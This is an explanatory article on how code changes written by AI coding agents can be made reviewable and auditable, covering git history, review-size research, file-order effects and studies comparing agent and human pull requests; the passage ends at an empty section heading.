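# Making AI-written code changes reviewable: small changes, provenance and test evidence

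## How a code change is proposed, reviewed and recorded

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use. Many software companies and open-source projects require this. AI coding agents are programs built on a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. They now write a large part of the code at some companies, where engineers still have to approve the result. The form in which engineers receive a change affects a good deal how well they can review it. Anyone who looks into the change later has to rely on the records the project has kept.

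### One bug fix, from edit to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains of being charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. In the file that computes the charge, a developer finds that the code checks whether the total is greater than 50 (`>`) instead of at least 50 (`>=`). She adds the missing equals sign and a short test that would catch the mistake if it came back.

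Git, the version-control program that most projects use, can now list the lines she added and removed. That list is a diff:

```
--- a/shipping.py
+++ b/shipping.py
@@ -1,5 +1,5 @@
 def shipping_cost(total):
     """Return the delivery charge in euros."""
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5
--- a/test_shipping.py
+++ b/test_shipping.py
@@ -2,3 +2,6 @@
 
 def test_large_order_ships_free():
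     assert shipping_cost(80) == 0
+
+def test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free():
+    assert shipping_cost(50) == 0
```

A minus marks a deleted line and a plus marks an added one. The unmarked lines, up to three on each side of a change by default, are context to help the reader find the place. This diff has two hunks. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026), a test of how well agents can sort a finished patch into steps, defines a hunk as an unbroken block of added and deleted lines. Git lets a developer choose individual hunks when she saves her work, so she could save the correction and leave out the test.

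She saves both together as a commit, a step in the project's history with a diff, an author, a date and a message. Her message might be "Free delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros". Each commit points to the one before it, so anyone with a copy of the project can trace its history back to the beginning. For now her commit is on a branch, a separate line of the history, and the shop still runs the old code.

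To get the fix into the main line, she opens a pull request (PR) on GitHub or a similar hosting site. A PR is a proposal to merge one or more commits, with a page for discussion and approval. Opening it starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server fetches the branch, builds the program, runs the tests and posts the result on the page.

A colleague then reads the diff. He asks in a comment whether the 50 euros count before or after a discount code. She checks, answers, and adds another commit if needed. When he is satisfied, he approves the change. A human review with at least one written comment is called a substantive review, and a human approval without any comment is called a silent approval. These terms describe only the written record, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to comment on.

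After the approval, someone merges the PR, which adds its commits to the main line. Some teams have the site squash the commits into one first. If the fix turns out to be wrong, for example because the finance department meant "above 50", the team can revert it. Git then makes a new commit with the opposite diff, and both the mistake and its reversal stay in the history.

### What review is for, and what the history is for

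The obvious purpose of review is to find defects. The shop fix passed CI, but the developer wrote the code and the test from the same reading of the rule, so the test could not expose an error in that reading. The question about discount codes can expose such an error.

Review also spreads knowledge. Once the colleague has read the fix, two people know how the shop computes delivery charges, which helps if the charges go wrong again while one of them is on holiday. Review also assigns responsibility, because an approval adds a second person's name to the change. Both purposes matter more when an agent wrote the code. The reviewer may be the first person to understand it, and an agent cannot be held responsible, so responsibility rests with whoever requested the change and whoever approved it, however the commit is labelled.

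The history is most useful after the merge, usually when something breaks. Suppose delivery charges were right on 1 March and wrong on 1 April, with 1,000 commits in between. Reading them all would take days. The command `git bisect` checks out the version halfway along, and the developer, or a script, tests it. If that version works, the fault was introduced later; if it fails, the fault was introduced there or earlier. Each test halves the range, so finding the faulty commit among *n* commits takes about log₂ *n* tests, or about ten here. The developer can probably see the fault at once if that commit changed four lines, but still has most of the work to do if it changed 4,000.

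Bisecting requires the program to run at every point where the search might stop. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small patch that adjusts the logging level and switches the default storage backend from "local" to "sqlite". The switch takes two edits, one to the table of available backends and one to the name of the default. If only one of them is in place, whichever it is, the program looks up a name that the table lacks and crashes on loading. A developer whose search stops between the two edits gets a crash unrelated to the fault she is looking for. For this reason, as Jiang and colleagues note, the Linux kernel's guidelines require the kernel to build and run properly after every patch in a series.

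The same patch shows how the history helps a team undo changes. If the new backend causes problems, the team will want to restore the old one but keep the new logging level. If the logging edit is in one commit and the two backend edits are in another, they can just revert the backend commit. If all three edits are in one commit, it is a tangled change, meaning one that mixes purposes. Reverting it also removes the logging change, so someone has to separate the edits by hand, possibly during an outage.

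Lin and colleagues point out that the commit history also serves as a stock of examples. A new feature may need a new class, a line in a configuration file, a file of type declarations and a test. A developer or agent searching the history can copy the complete pattern if one commit contains all four. But if someone forgot the configuration line and added it in an unrelated commit a week later, the search may find only the incomplete original, and the same bug can reappear.

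An auditor at a bank, for example, may want to know who changed the code that computes interest, whether somebody else approved the change, and which tests ran before it went live. Git records each commit's author, date and message, but the hosting site usually stores the approval, discussion and CI result, and an ordinary copy of the repository does not include them. A company that moves its code to another host can therefore lose the evidence that anyone checked it. CI services also often delete old logs.

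### Reviewability and auditability

These purposes call for two properties in a change, and a change can have either without the other. Reviewability is how easily a person can judge, before merging, whether the change is right. Auditability is how easily someone can later establish what changed, what or who changed it, why, and what evidence the approver relied on.

Suppose the developer makes the delivery fix from an account the whole team shares. She writes "fix" as the commit message, shows the diff to a colleague on her screen, hears "looks fine", and puts the commit straight on the main line. The change is very easy to review, and the colleague did review it. But almost nothing survives except the diff, so a year later nobody can establish who wrote the line, whether an agent suggested it, why the threshold moved or who agreed to the change.

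Suppose an agent PR, a pull request whose code an agent mainly wrote, changes 6,000 lines in 90 files. Its record includes the model's name and version, the full text of the instructions, the engineer who started the session, every CI result, and the time of approval. An auditor can reconstruct the change's history from this record in an afternoon. She can also see that someone approved the PR without comment four minutes after it opened. Nobody can judge 6,000 lines in four minutes, so she can conclude that the change was merged unread.

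More record-keeping would not have helped with the agent PR before it was merged. Splitting the delivery fix into even smaller changes would not have shown who approved it.

### What a coding agent hands over

An agent starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, please fix". It searches the project, opens and edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, for minutes or hours. Lin and colleagues write that in one session an agent may explore several possible fixes, touch many files, add tests, refactor nearby code (rearrange it without changing what it does) and update configuration. The user widens the scope further with corrections and extra requests.

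In the shop's code, the agent might correct the comparison, find two more files with their own delivery thresholds, move all three numbers into a shared settings file, rename a function and rewrite the tests to match. Each step is defensible, but a reviewer who expected a one-character change would have six files to review.

All of this tends to arrive as one patch because the edits pile up in a single working copy and the session ends when the tests pass or the request looks fulfilled. The agent makes no commits along the way unless someone asks for them or the tool makes them by default. The final diff compares only the first and last states of the files, so it doesn't show the order of the edits, which edits belong together, or which attempts the agent abandoned. The usual tests of coding agents haven't encouraged separate commits either. As Lin and colleagues point out, these tests score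 whether the final patch is correct and don't measure how the history is organised.

Telling the agent to commit as it works is of limited help to reviewers. If the agent misunderstands the request, builds the wrong thing and then backtracks, the commits include the mistaken work, and a reviewer who reads them in order spends time on code that a later commit deletes.

A single patch can hide several separate changes, even when people wrote the code. Lin and colleagues took 800 runs of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects and combined each run into one diff. Each run came from one developer, with no gap longer than 48 hours. The median diff had 12 hunks in 6 files. The mean was 51 hunks because some diffs were far larger, even though Lin and colleagues excluded anything above 2,000 lines. In 35.4% of the runs, at least one file contained hunks from different commits. A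 reviewer who tries to separate the purposes file by file will therefore fail in about a third of these cases, even though the developers had originally committed the changes separately.

### How much code AI writes, by the companies' own count

Most of the figures on AI's share of new code come from companies that sell AI. In the best-known example, Google's chief executive wrote on 22 April 2026 that AI generates 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next '26*). The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Pichai does not explain whether the percentage is of lines, characters or whole changes, or how Google treats a line that AI suggested and an engineer then rewrote. "Approved" is also vague, since it covers both a substantive review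 and an approval without comment.

By October 2026, Pichai himself was calling the figure for how much code AI writes "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes the remark from a podcast. He preferred to talk about changelists, Google's term for submitted changes, and rollbacks, its term for reversals. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports him saying that changelists rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model. The share of changes that Google reversed fell by nearly half if he meant the number of rollbacks, or by a third if he meant the share itself. Either would be good news, but four weeks is too short to count rollbacks caused by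 faults that take two months to surface. Mint also rightly notes that the figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more explicit about its method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the attribution system misses some lines and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no human typed.

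A newer figure, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and several of its operating metrics lack independent verification, according to the filing itself. The rise from 80% to more than 90% may therefore reflect a real increase, a wider definition of a contribution, or both.

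Anthropic's figures for volume have the same problem. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing's figure for the third quarter is more than 45 times, but it is an average, and it covers code "contributed" rather than merged. A few engineers who each run many agents can raise an average a lot without changing what the typical engineer does. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human review has become a new bottleneck.

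Estimates of how much code AI writes can vary widely within one company, even in a single month. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code, while a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a company-wide range of 70% to 90%. Fortune cites much lower figures elsewhere, including about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and a study in the journal *Science* that attributed about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub to AI. The *Science* figure comes from outside the companies, but it is old for this field. Since late 2025 the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled, according to Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code.

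## Why people miss defects in large diffs

Like any reviewer, an engineer who approves an agent's work has to work out what the change is for, find the surrounding code that the diff leaves out, trace how the changed places affect one another, and look for anything missing. This may take a few minutes for a four-line change, but each task gets harder for a different reason as the diff grows.

### Reading a change

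The six-file version of the delivery fix also adds a settings file and renames a function, but the request covers only the corrected comparison. The reviewer has to guess the purpose of the other edits, and until she knows it, she can't tell whether they are mistakes or deliberate changes. If a threshold changes from 100 euros to 50 when the agent moves it into the settings file, the agent may have made an error, or somebody may have asked for the change halfway through the session.

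Looking over the whole change before studying the details helps reviewers find defects sooner. *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, whose own experiment concerns separated changes, summarises eye-tracking work in which reviewers who spent longer on this first read through all the code found the defect sooner. A first read of 60 lines takes a minute or two, but nobody gets an overview of 6,000 lines that way.

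Next, the reviewer needs to understand the code around each edit. The unchanged lines that Git prints are enough for a function as short as the delivery calculation, but they don't show which other functions call it or whether the total they pass in already includes a discount. She has to open other files to find out, and do the same for most hunks. By the sixth file, she may have forgotten what she learned about the first.

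To trace a change's effects, a reviewer has to keep two or more parts of the code in mind at once. In the storage example from Jiang and colleagues, the edit to the default backend looks like a harmless name change when read alone. To tell whether it will crash the program, the reviewer also has to remember or look up what the table of available backends contains.

Omissions are harder still to notice, because a diff marks only what changed. If the shop has a fourth delivery threshold in a file that the agent never opened, nothing in the diff refers to it. The reviewer can notice the gap only by working out what a complete change would contain and comparing the diff with that. The list of expected edits is short for a one-line fix, but for a change to 90 files she would have to draw up a long list and check it against thousands of lines.

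### Counting pairs of hunks

The tracing can grow much faster than the number of hunks. In a simple model, any two hunks in a diff might affect each other, and the reviewer considers each pair once. Each of *n* hunks can pair with *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A diff with 12 hunks, the median in Lin and colleagues' sample of combined commits, has 66 pairs. A diff with 51 hunks, the mean, has 1,275.

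If the 12 hunks belong to four independent groups of three, and the reviewer gets each group separately, she considers three pairs per group, or 12 in all. She no longer considers the 54 pairs that join hunks from different groups.

She can safely skip that work only if none of the 54 pairs interact. If the table of backends is in one group and the name of the default is in another, each group looks fine on its own, but the program may still crash. Splitting the change makes it less likely that anyone will look at both halves together, especially if different people review them. Someone therefore still has to check, in some form, that the 54 pairs don't interact. This can be quick when two hunks share no function, variable or setting, but it is slower when their only connection is a database that both write to.

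The model is crude in other ways too. A reviewer dismisses most pairs at a glance, and some faults depend on three hunks. The count also leaves out the effects of changed code on unchanged code, which splitting the diff does not reduce.

### An experiment with known defects

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested the effect of change size under controlled conditions. Fifty people, mostly professional developers, each reviewed one small and two larger changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The researchers had planted most of the defects, so they knew how many the changes contained, which is rarely known in a real review.

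| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Changed parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found, mean | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| Share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Review time, mean | 8.5 min | 23.9 min | 26.9 min |
| Lines per hour, from the means | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |

Since some defects are easier to spot than others, Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers found the same kind of defect in different changes. The defect was a method call with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found it. Large change A contained two such swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed A straight after the small change, nine (36%) found one and eight (32%) found the other. Ten of the 25 caught the swap in the small change but missed the first of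 the two in A, while none did the reverse.

A swapped argument is a delocalised defect, meaning one that a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. In this case, the reader has to compare the call with the method's definition. The published means allow a rough comparison with defects visible in a single place. Participants found the delocalised defect in the small change 76% of the time, but only 35% of such defects in A and 21% in B. The share of other defects found fell less, from 50% in the small change to 35% in A and 41% in B. These results fit the idea that large diffs mainly make it harder to connect separate parts of the code, but they are only a hint, because the small change had just one delocalised defect and the three changes contained different mistakes.

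Forty-five participants took a test of working memory, the short-term storage people use while they combine pieces of information. They had to remember letters while doing sums. Their scores had a modest rank correlation with the number of delocalised defects they found (0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and almost none with the number of other defects (−0.01). Even for delocalised defects, the time people spent was a stronger factor than their memory.

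Baum and colleagues found nothing close to statistical significance when they tested whether people with lower memory scores lost more when they moved to the larger changes. Those people should have lost the most if overload explained the whole drop. The researchers could not tell whether participants had been overwhelmed or had decided to put in less effort than the task needed. The mean time fell from 30 minutes for the first large review to 21 for the second, which suggests the latter.

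The setting differed from ordinary work because participants didn't know the code, couldn't question its author, and faced far more defects than they would in industry. The small change always came first, so fatigue may have made reviewers do worse on the large ones, although the gap in detecting swaps was about the same in the first large review as in the second. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, only 50 completed the experiment. Those who dropped out had done worse on that review, so a less determined group might have missed more defects.

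### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Teams that limit the size of reviews usually rely, directly or indirectly, on a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. SmartBear, which ran the analysis and sold the review tool Cisco's developers used, summarized the study in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of conferencing software. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit for one review and 400 the absolute maximum, that reviewers should read no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and that they should stop after 60 to 90 minutes. *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook by Duerschmid, still teaches the "400-Line Rule".

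The full account of SmartBear's study at Cisco is a chapter in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book by SmartBear's founder Jason Cohen, who told Dr. Dobb's that the study used "our tool". Conley critiques the chapter and quotes its main figures in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. SmartBear did not fully trust the defects that Cisco's developers had logged, so it drew 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. It found none in 61% of them. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, counting any code change that would not have happened without the review, even a better variable name. Mäntylä and Lassenius analyzed 32 other reviews in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* and found that 75% of defects did not affect what the software visibly did.

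The recommended line limit is based on defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the drop doesn't show how many reviewers missed. If the largest reviews consisted mostly of moved or copied code, density would drop even if reviewers found every defect. The sample must have included very large reviews, because its 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each, which is more than three times the recommended maximum.

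Another problem with the limit on speed is partly arithmetic. Density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the number of lines read per hour. According to the chapter, the number found per hour hardly depended on the size of the review, and SmartBear tells readers to expect about 15. At that rate, someone who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and someone who reads 900 finds about 17. A graph of density against speed will therefore slope downwards even if fast readers find as many defects per hour as slow ones.

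Still, the fast reader found the same 15 defects in three times as much code, so she missed more if the code was equally faulty throughout. This may be because reviewers don't give large changes proportionally more time. Atlassian's *Creating Optimal Reviews* (2011) supports this explanation, reporting that time per file fell sharply over the first ten files and kept falling. Atlassian also sells review tools, but its graphs at least record time directly.

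Reviewers could spend five hours on a 1,000-line change, but they would have to spread those hours over several sittings. SmartBear got its one-hour limit partly by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, which adds no new evidence. Other evidence comes from a curve in *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010), reproduced from research Dunsmore published in 2000. According to O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, the chapter that discusses the curve, reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes until roughly the 60-minute mark, when the rate suddenly drops.

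SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* later said that reading 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes "should yield 70-90% defect discovery". The Cisco figures can't support any such percentage, because calculating one requires knowing the total number of defects. Baum and colleagues did know the total, and their participants found 59% of the defects in a 31-line change.

The study also found that reviewers caught hardly any defects in changes the author had annotated beforehand, which made up about 15% of the reviews. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only that the code matched the explanation. SmartBear read 300 of the annotated reviews and favoured the first explanation, citing reviewers who had argued with the notes. Conley leans towards the second and observes that the chapter doesn't report how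 often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines. The question remains open, and it affects any large change submitted with a fluent description.

### Files near the end of the list

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically by path, and many people start at the top. Reviewers started with the first file in more than half of the reviews that Bacchelli (2022) describes, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one on the list.

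Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found that files shown earlier in 219,476 PRs from 138 Java projects received more comments, even after allowing for the number of lines added and other differences. They then had 106 participants review a five-file change with one defect in the first file and another in the last, swapping the two files in half of the experimental conditions. In one defect, similar to the delivery mistake, a comment promised a discount from membership level 2 upwards, but the code gave it only above level 2. Participants had 64% lower odds of finding this defect when its file came last.

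Odds are the ratio of reviewers who find a defect to those who miss it. If half of all reviewers would catch the mistake in the first file, the odds are 1 to 1. A 64% cut lowers them to 0.36 to 1, so about 26% would catch it in the last file. The second defect was a missing `break` statement that made the program apply the wrong shipping charge, and its position made no difference. Position mattered for the first defect even though the files had only 44 to 63 lines each and the whole change was well below SmartBear's 400-line maximum.

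In real projects, the link between a file's position in the diff and later bugs looks much weaker. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, traced files from 330,343 multi-file PRs and found that later bug fixes involved 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. A rate above half suggests a very broad measure, since a file that people edit constantly will turn up in bug fixes whatever happened in one review. A simple comparison by position also partly compares small PRs with large ones, because only PRs with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file.

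They also found that each additional file in a PR cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. If that ratio holds for every added file, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Yet the files that received comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later, which may be because reviewers comment most on files that are already troublesome.

In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) also surveyed 1,355 developers about alphabetical order. Only 10.2% called it optimal, 57.6% said it made them switch context more, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. These are opinions, and the one experiment cited here that tested better orders was inconclusive. Baum and colleagues put related parts next to each other for some reviews and scattered them in others. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with related parts together and 7.0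 with them scattered, but results varied so much between people that chance could easily explain the difference.

### Size, difficulty and the line count

None of these studies isolates size as the cause. That would require giving two groups the same hunks with the same defects and padding one group's diff with harmless, unrelated edits. Baum and colleagues compared the same type of defect, swapped arguments, in a smaller and a larger change, but the larger change was also harder to understand. In real projects, large changes usually also differ from small ones in difficulty, urgency and the time people give them. Rahman and colleagues found the lowest rate of later bug fixes in PRs of around ten files, with higher rates for very small and very large ones. They suggest that a tiny PR may lack context. Another possible explanation is that people often make tiny PRs to patch code that was already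 fragile.

Line count was a poor predictor of the share of defects participants found in the two large jEdit changes. Change A had more than twice as many lines as change B, but participants found 35% of the defects in each. They reviewed A at about 1,230 lines an hour, and according to AgileConnection, a reviewer going that fast probably isn't looking at the code at all. But much of A was moved code, which is quick to review, while B had more complicated logic. The pair model predicts the result no better. It rates B as twice as demanding as A, because B's 21 changed parts form 210 pairs and A's 15 form 105.

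Google's public advice to its engineers treats the size of a change as more than a count of lines. Google considers 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, but sets no fixed limit and leaves the decision to the reviewer. A change of 200 lines may be fine in one file but too large if spread across 50 files. Google also makes exceptions for deleting whole files and for changes made by a trusted automatic tool. This advice is one company's working practice, and the particular numbers are not based on measurement.

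Counting changed lines is a misleading way to judge how hard a diff is to review. If a program mentions a function on 200 lines, renaming it produces 200 deleted and 200 added lines, which reaches SmartBear's maximum. The original delivery fix, without its test, has one of each. Yet a reviewer can recognise the rename's pattern and finish in minutes, whereas for the delivery fix she may have to ask the finance department what the rule is. The rename becomes dangerous when the diff also contains a different kind of change. After 150 identical substitutions she has every reason to skim the rest, and if the agent also changed a `>` to a `>=` on line 173, she will probably miss it.

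## How changes written by AI agents differ

A long diff is hard to check whoever wrote it, but changes from coding agents may also differ from a colleague's in ways other than length. They may mix purposes more often, or duplicate existing code. The reviewer may have nobody to ask why the code changed, and neat code with a fluent description no longer shows that anyone took care over it. Researchers have measured several of these differences, mostly on one collection of public PRs.

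### The AIDev dataset

The AIDev dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests (PRs) from 116,211 GitHub projects, gathered up to 1 August 2025. Five AI agents wrote them: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. For most PRs, the dataset has only basic facts such as the title, description, dates and outcome. For a curated subset of 33,596 PRs, it also includes diffs, commits, review comments and linked bug reports. This subset comes from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

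The collectors found agent PRs by searching for marks that agents leave, such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a PR opened from Devin's own account. Their earlier paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), lists the searches. A developer who lets an agent write code in her editor and then opens the PR from an ordinary branch leaves no such mark. Her PR may end up in a human comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

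Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 curated PRs from five agents, and Claude Code wrote only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Codex PRs therefore carry about 65% of the weight in an average over the subset.

Many papers from 2026 use AIDev because MSR, a research conference on mining software repositories, chose it as the dataset for that year's competition. These papers share the same PRs and labelling mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate studies. Most of them also describe the agents of early and mid-2025. The agents had changed a good deal by October 2026, when papers such as *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* were still using these PRs.

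### Are agent PRs larger?

The published comparisons disagree. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, made the most closely matched comparison of agent and human work. They searched GitHub, instead of using AIDev, for PRs from 24 February to 30 April 2025 whose descriptions contained the line "Generated with Claude Code". They then paired these with PRs that the same developers had written without the agent in the same projects, which gave 567 PRs of each kind from 157 projects. When first submitted, the median agent PR added 48 lines and the median human PR 24. Both touched two files and deleted about the same number of lines (7 and 8).

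Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found the opposite in AIDev. Across 24,014 merged agent PRs and 5,081 merged human ones, the human PRs added more lines, deleted more and touched more files. But they added up the lines in every commit of a PR, which can inflate the total. If a developer merges the main branch into her own while she works, the merge commit can bring in other people's changes, which then count towards her PR.

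Merge commits can distort comparisons of PR size. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines the AIDev PRs meant to make programs run faster. Of the 15,284 records of changed files in these PRs, 10,166 came from merge commits, and Peng and colleagues removed them. Before the removal, the human PRs had about 89 records each and the agent PRs about 22. Afterwards, the remaining 324 agent PRs and 83 human PRs had similar median size and complexity, although the agent PRs varied more and included more extreme outliers. Some of the extra outliers are to be expected, because there were almost four times as many agent PRs. Ogenrwot and Businge describe no such removal, so their human PRs may look larger than they were.

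In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) suggest, as a possible reason why agent PRs merge faster, that they may be "more focused and limited in scope". When they compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with as many human ones from the same Python projects and periods, the result depended on the agent.

Cliff's delta measures these differences. It is the chance that a randomly drawn agent PR is larger than a randomly drawn human PR, minus the chance that it is smaller. For changed lines, delta was 0.287 for Claude Code, which means the agent PR would be larger in about 64% of draws if there were no ties. It was 0.269 for Devin and −0.174 for Copilot. The difference was negligible for Codex (−0.101) and Cursor (−0.044).

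| Study | Agent PRs | Human PRs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567, all Claude Code | 567, same developers and projects | Agents add more lines (median 48 v 24) |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 24,014 merged, five agents | 5,081 merged, more popular projects | Agent PRs smaller |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 merged, five agents | 2,275 merged, same projects and periods | Claude Code and Devin larger, Copilot smaller, others about equal |
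| Peng and colleagues | 324 on performance | 83 on performance, more popular projects | Similar medians, more extreme agent outliers |

Differences between the groups studied explain much of the disagreement. Watanabe and colleagues studied only Claude Code, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that it produced larger changes than people did. Codex dominates AIDev, so pooled results are weak evidence about Claude Code. AIDev's human PRs also come from projects with at least 500 stars, while its curated agent PRs come from projects with at least 100. Peng and colleagues warn that this mismatch can bias the make-up and size of the sample. It could also distort comparisons of PR size if the size of people's changes varies with a project's popularity. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared Codex with people in the same projects, the difference in size almost disappeared. Studies of merged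 PRs also leave out many of the largest agent PRs, because maintainers merge large ones less often.

Agent patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, are reportedly about twice as long as the human fixes. Both address the same problems, whereas on GitHub developers choose which tasks to give an agent. The lengths are still not directly comparable, because the human fix is the version that passed review, with its tests stored separately, while the agent's patch is a first draft that may include tests and leftover scripts.

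A few enormous PRs could also produce contradictory results. Suppose 100 human PRs change 50 lines each, while 95 agent PRs change 30 lines each and five more change 3,000 each. The median agent PR is smaller than the median human one, and a randomly chosen agent PR is smaller than a human one 95% of the time. Yet the agents changed 17,850 lines in total and the people 5,000, and five PRs account for 84% of the agents' lines. Peng and colleagues found outliers that fit this pattern, but Ogenrwot and Businge found the longer tail of large changes among human PRs, so the explanation remains unproven.

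Reviewers therefore have no good reason to expect every agent PR to be long. These projects are all public, and PRs inside a company may differ.

### Several purposes in one PR

An approval applies to everything in a PR. In the six-file version of the delivery fix, a reviewer may want the corrected comparison but not the renamed function. She then has to ask for a new version or accept the rename to get the fix.

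Watanabe and colleagues read 213 of the merged Claude Code PRs and 221 of the human ones and labelled each with its purposes, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or updating documentation. They gave more than one label to 85 agent PRs (39.9%) and 27 human PRs (12.2%). But the most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix. The original delivery fix and its test would count as two purposes, and a reviewer is better off with both, so the share of tangled agent PRs must be below 39.9%. Part of the gap may also come from the PR descriptions, because an agent that lists everything it did gives the raters more to label.

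By contrast, *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of changes that agents and people wrote together, claims that these changes tend to be narrower in scope and that human commits often mix unrelated edits. Both findings could be right, since a PR can contain several narrow commits that serve different purposes.

Maintainers merged 475 of the 567 Claude Code PRs (83.8%) and 516 of the human ones (91.0%). The median time to merge was just over an hour for both. Watanabe and colleagues list excessive size among the main reasons for rejection and advise developers to split large PRs with several purposes, but the evidence that size was a main reason is thin. Of the 92 rejected agent PRs, 59 were closed without explanation. In 11 cases the project had chosen another solution, and five PRs existed only to run automatic checks. Size was the stated reason in three,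 including one for the design program SolveSpace, where the person who closed it promised smaller, more focused PRs instead. Maintainers may also have found some of the 59 too large without saying so.

### Code that the project already has

Suppose the shop already has a function that computes an order's total after discounts, and an agent that hasn't found it writes a second one. The new function looks sensible in the diff and passes its tests, so only a reviewer who knows about the old one can see the problem. Months later someone changes the discount rule in one function but not the other, and customers see one price in the basket and another on the invoice.

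Exact copies are easy for software to find, but an agent tends to write the same logic again with other names and a different structure. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, devised a measure for this kind of repetition. A language model turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions which do similar things get similar lists. For each new function in a PR, the researchers looked for the most similar function already in the project. They excluded functions that the PR had only moved or renamed. The PR's score is the highest similarity they found:

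MRS(*P*) = max cos(*v*(*f*), *v*(*g*)), over all new functions *f* and all existing functions *g*

Here *v* is the embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 617 PRs from crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, the average score was 0.2867 for agent PRs and 0.1532 for human ones. Agent and human PRs hardly differed on ordinary measures. Across a larger set of Python projects, agents added about as many lines per changed file as people did (23.8 versus 23.0) but removed fewer (16.6 versus 25.5).

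The scores average each PR's closest match, so they do not mean that 29% of the agents' code was redundant. A PR that adds 20 functions also has more chances of a close match than one that adds two. Test functions often resemble one another, so agents may score higher partly because they write more tests. Huang and colleagues measured repetition in only one project because the calculation required a lot of computation.

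Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that projects removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.10% of those that people had added. Among those removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agent code and 34 days for human code. Developers may be deleting agent code that the projects didn't need, but they may also be revising it quickly while still working on the same feature.

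### Context outside the diff

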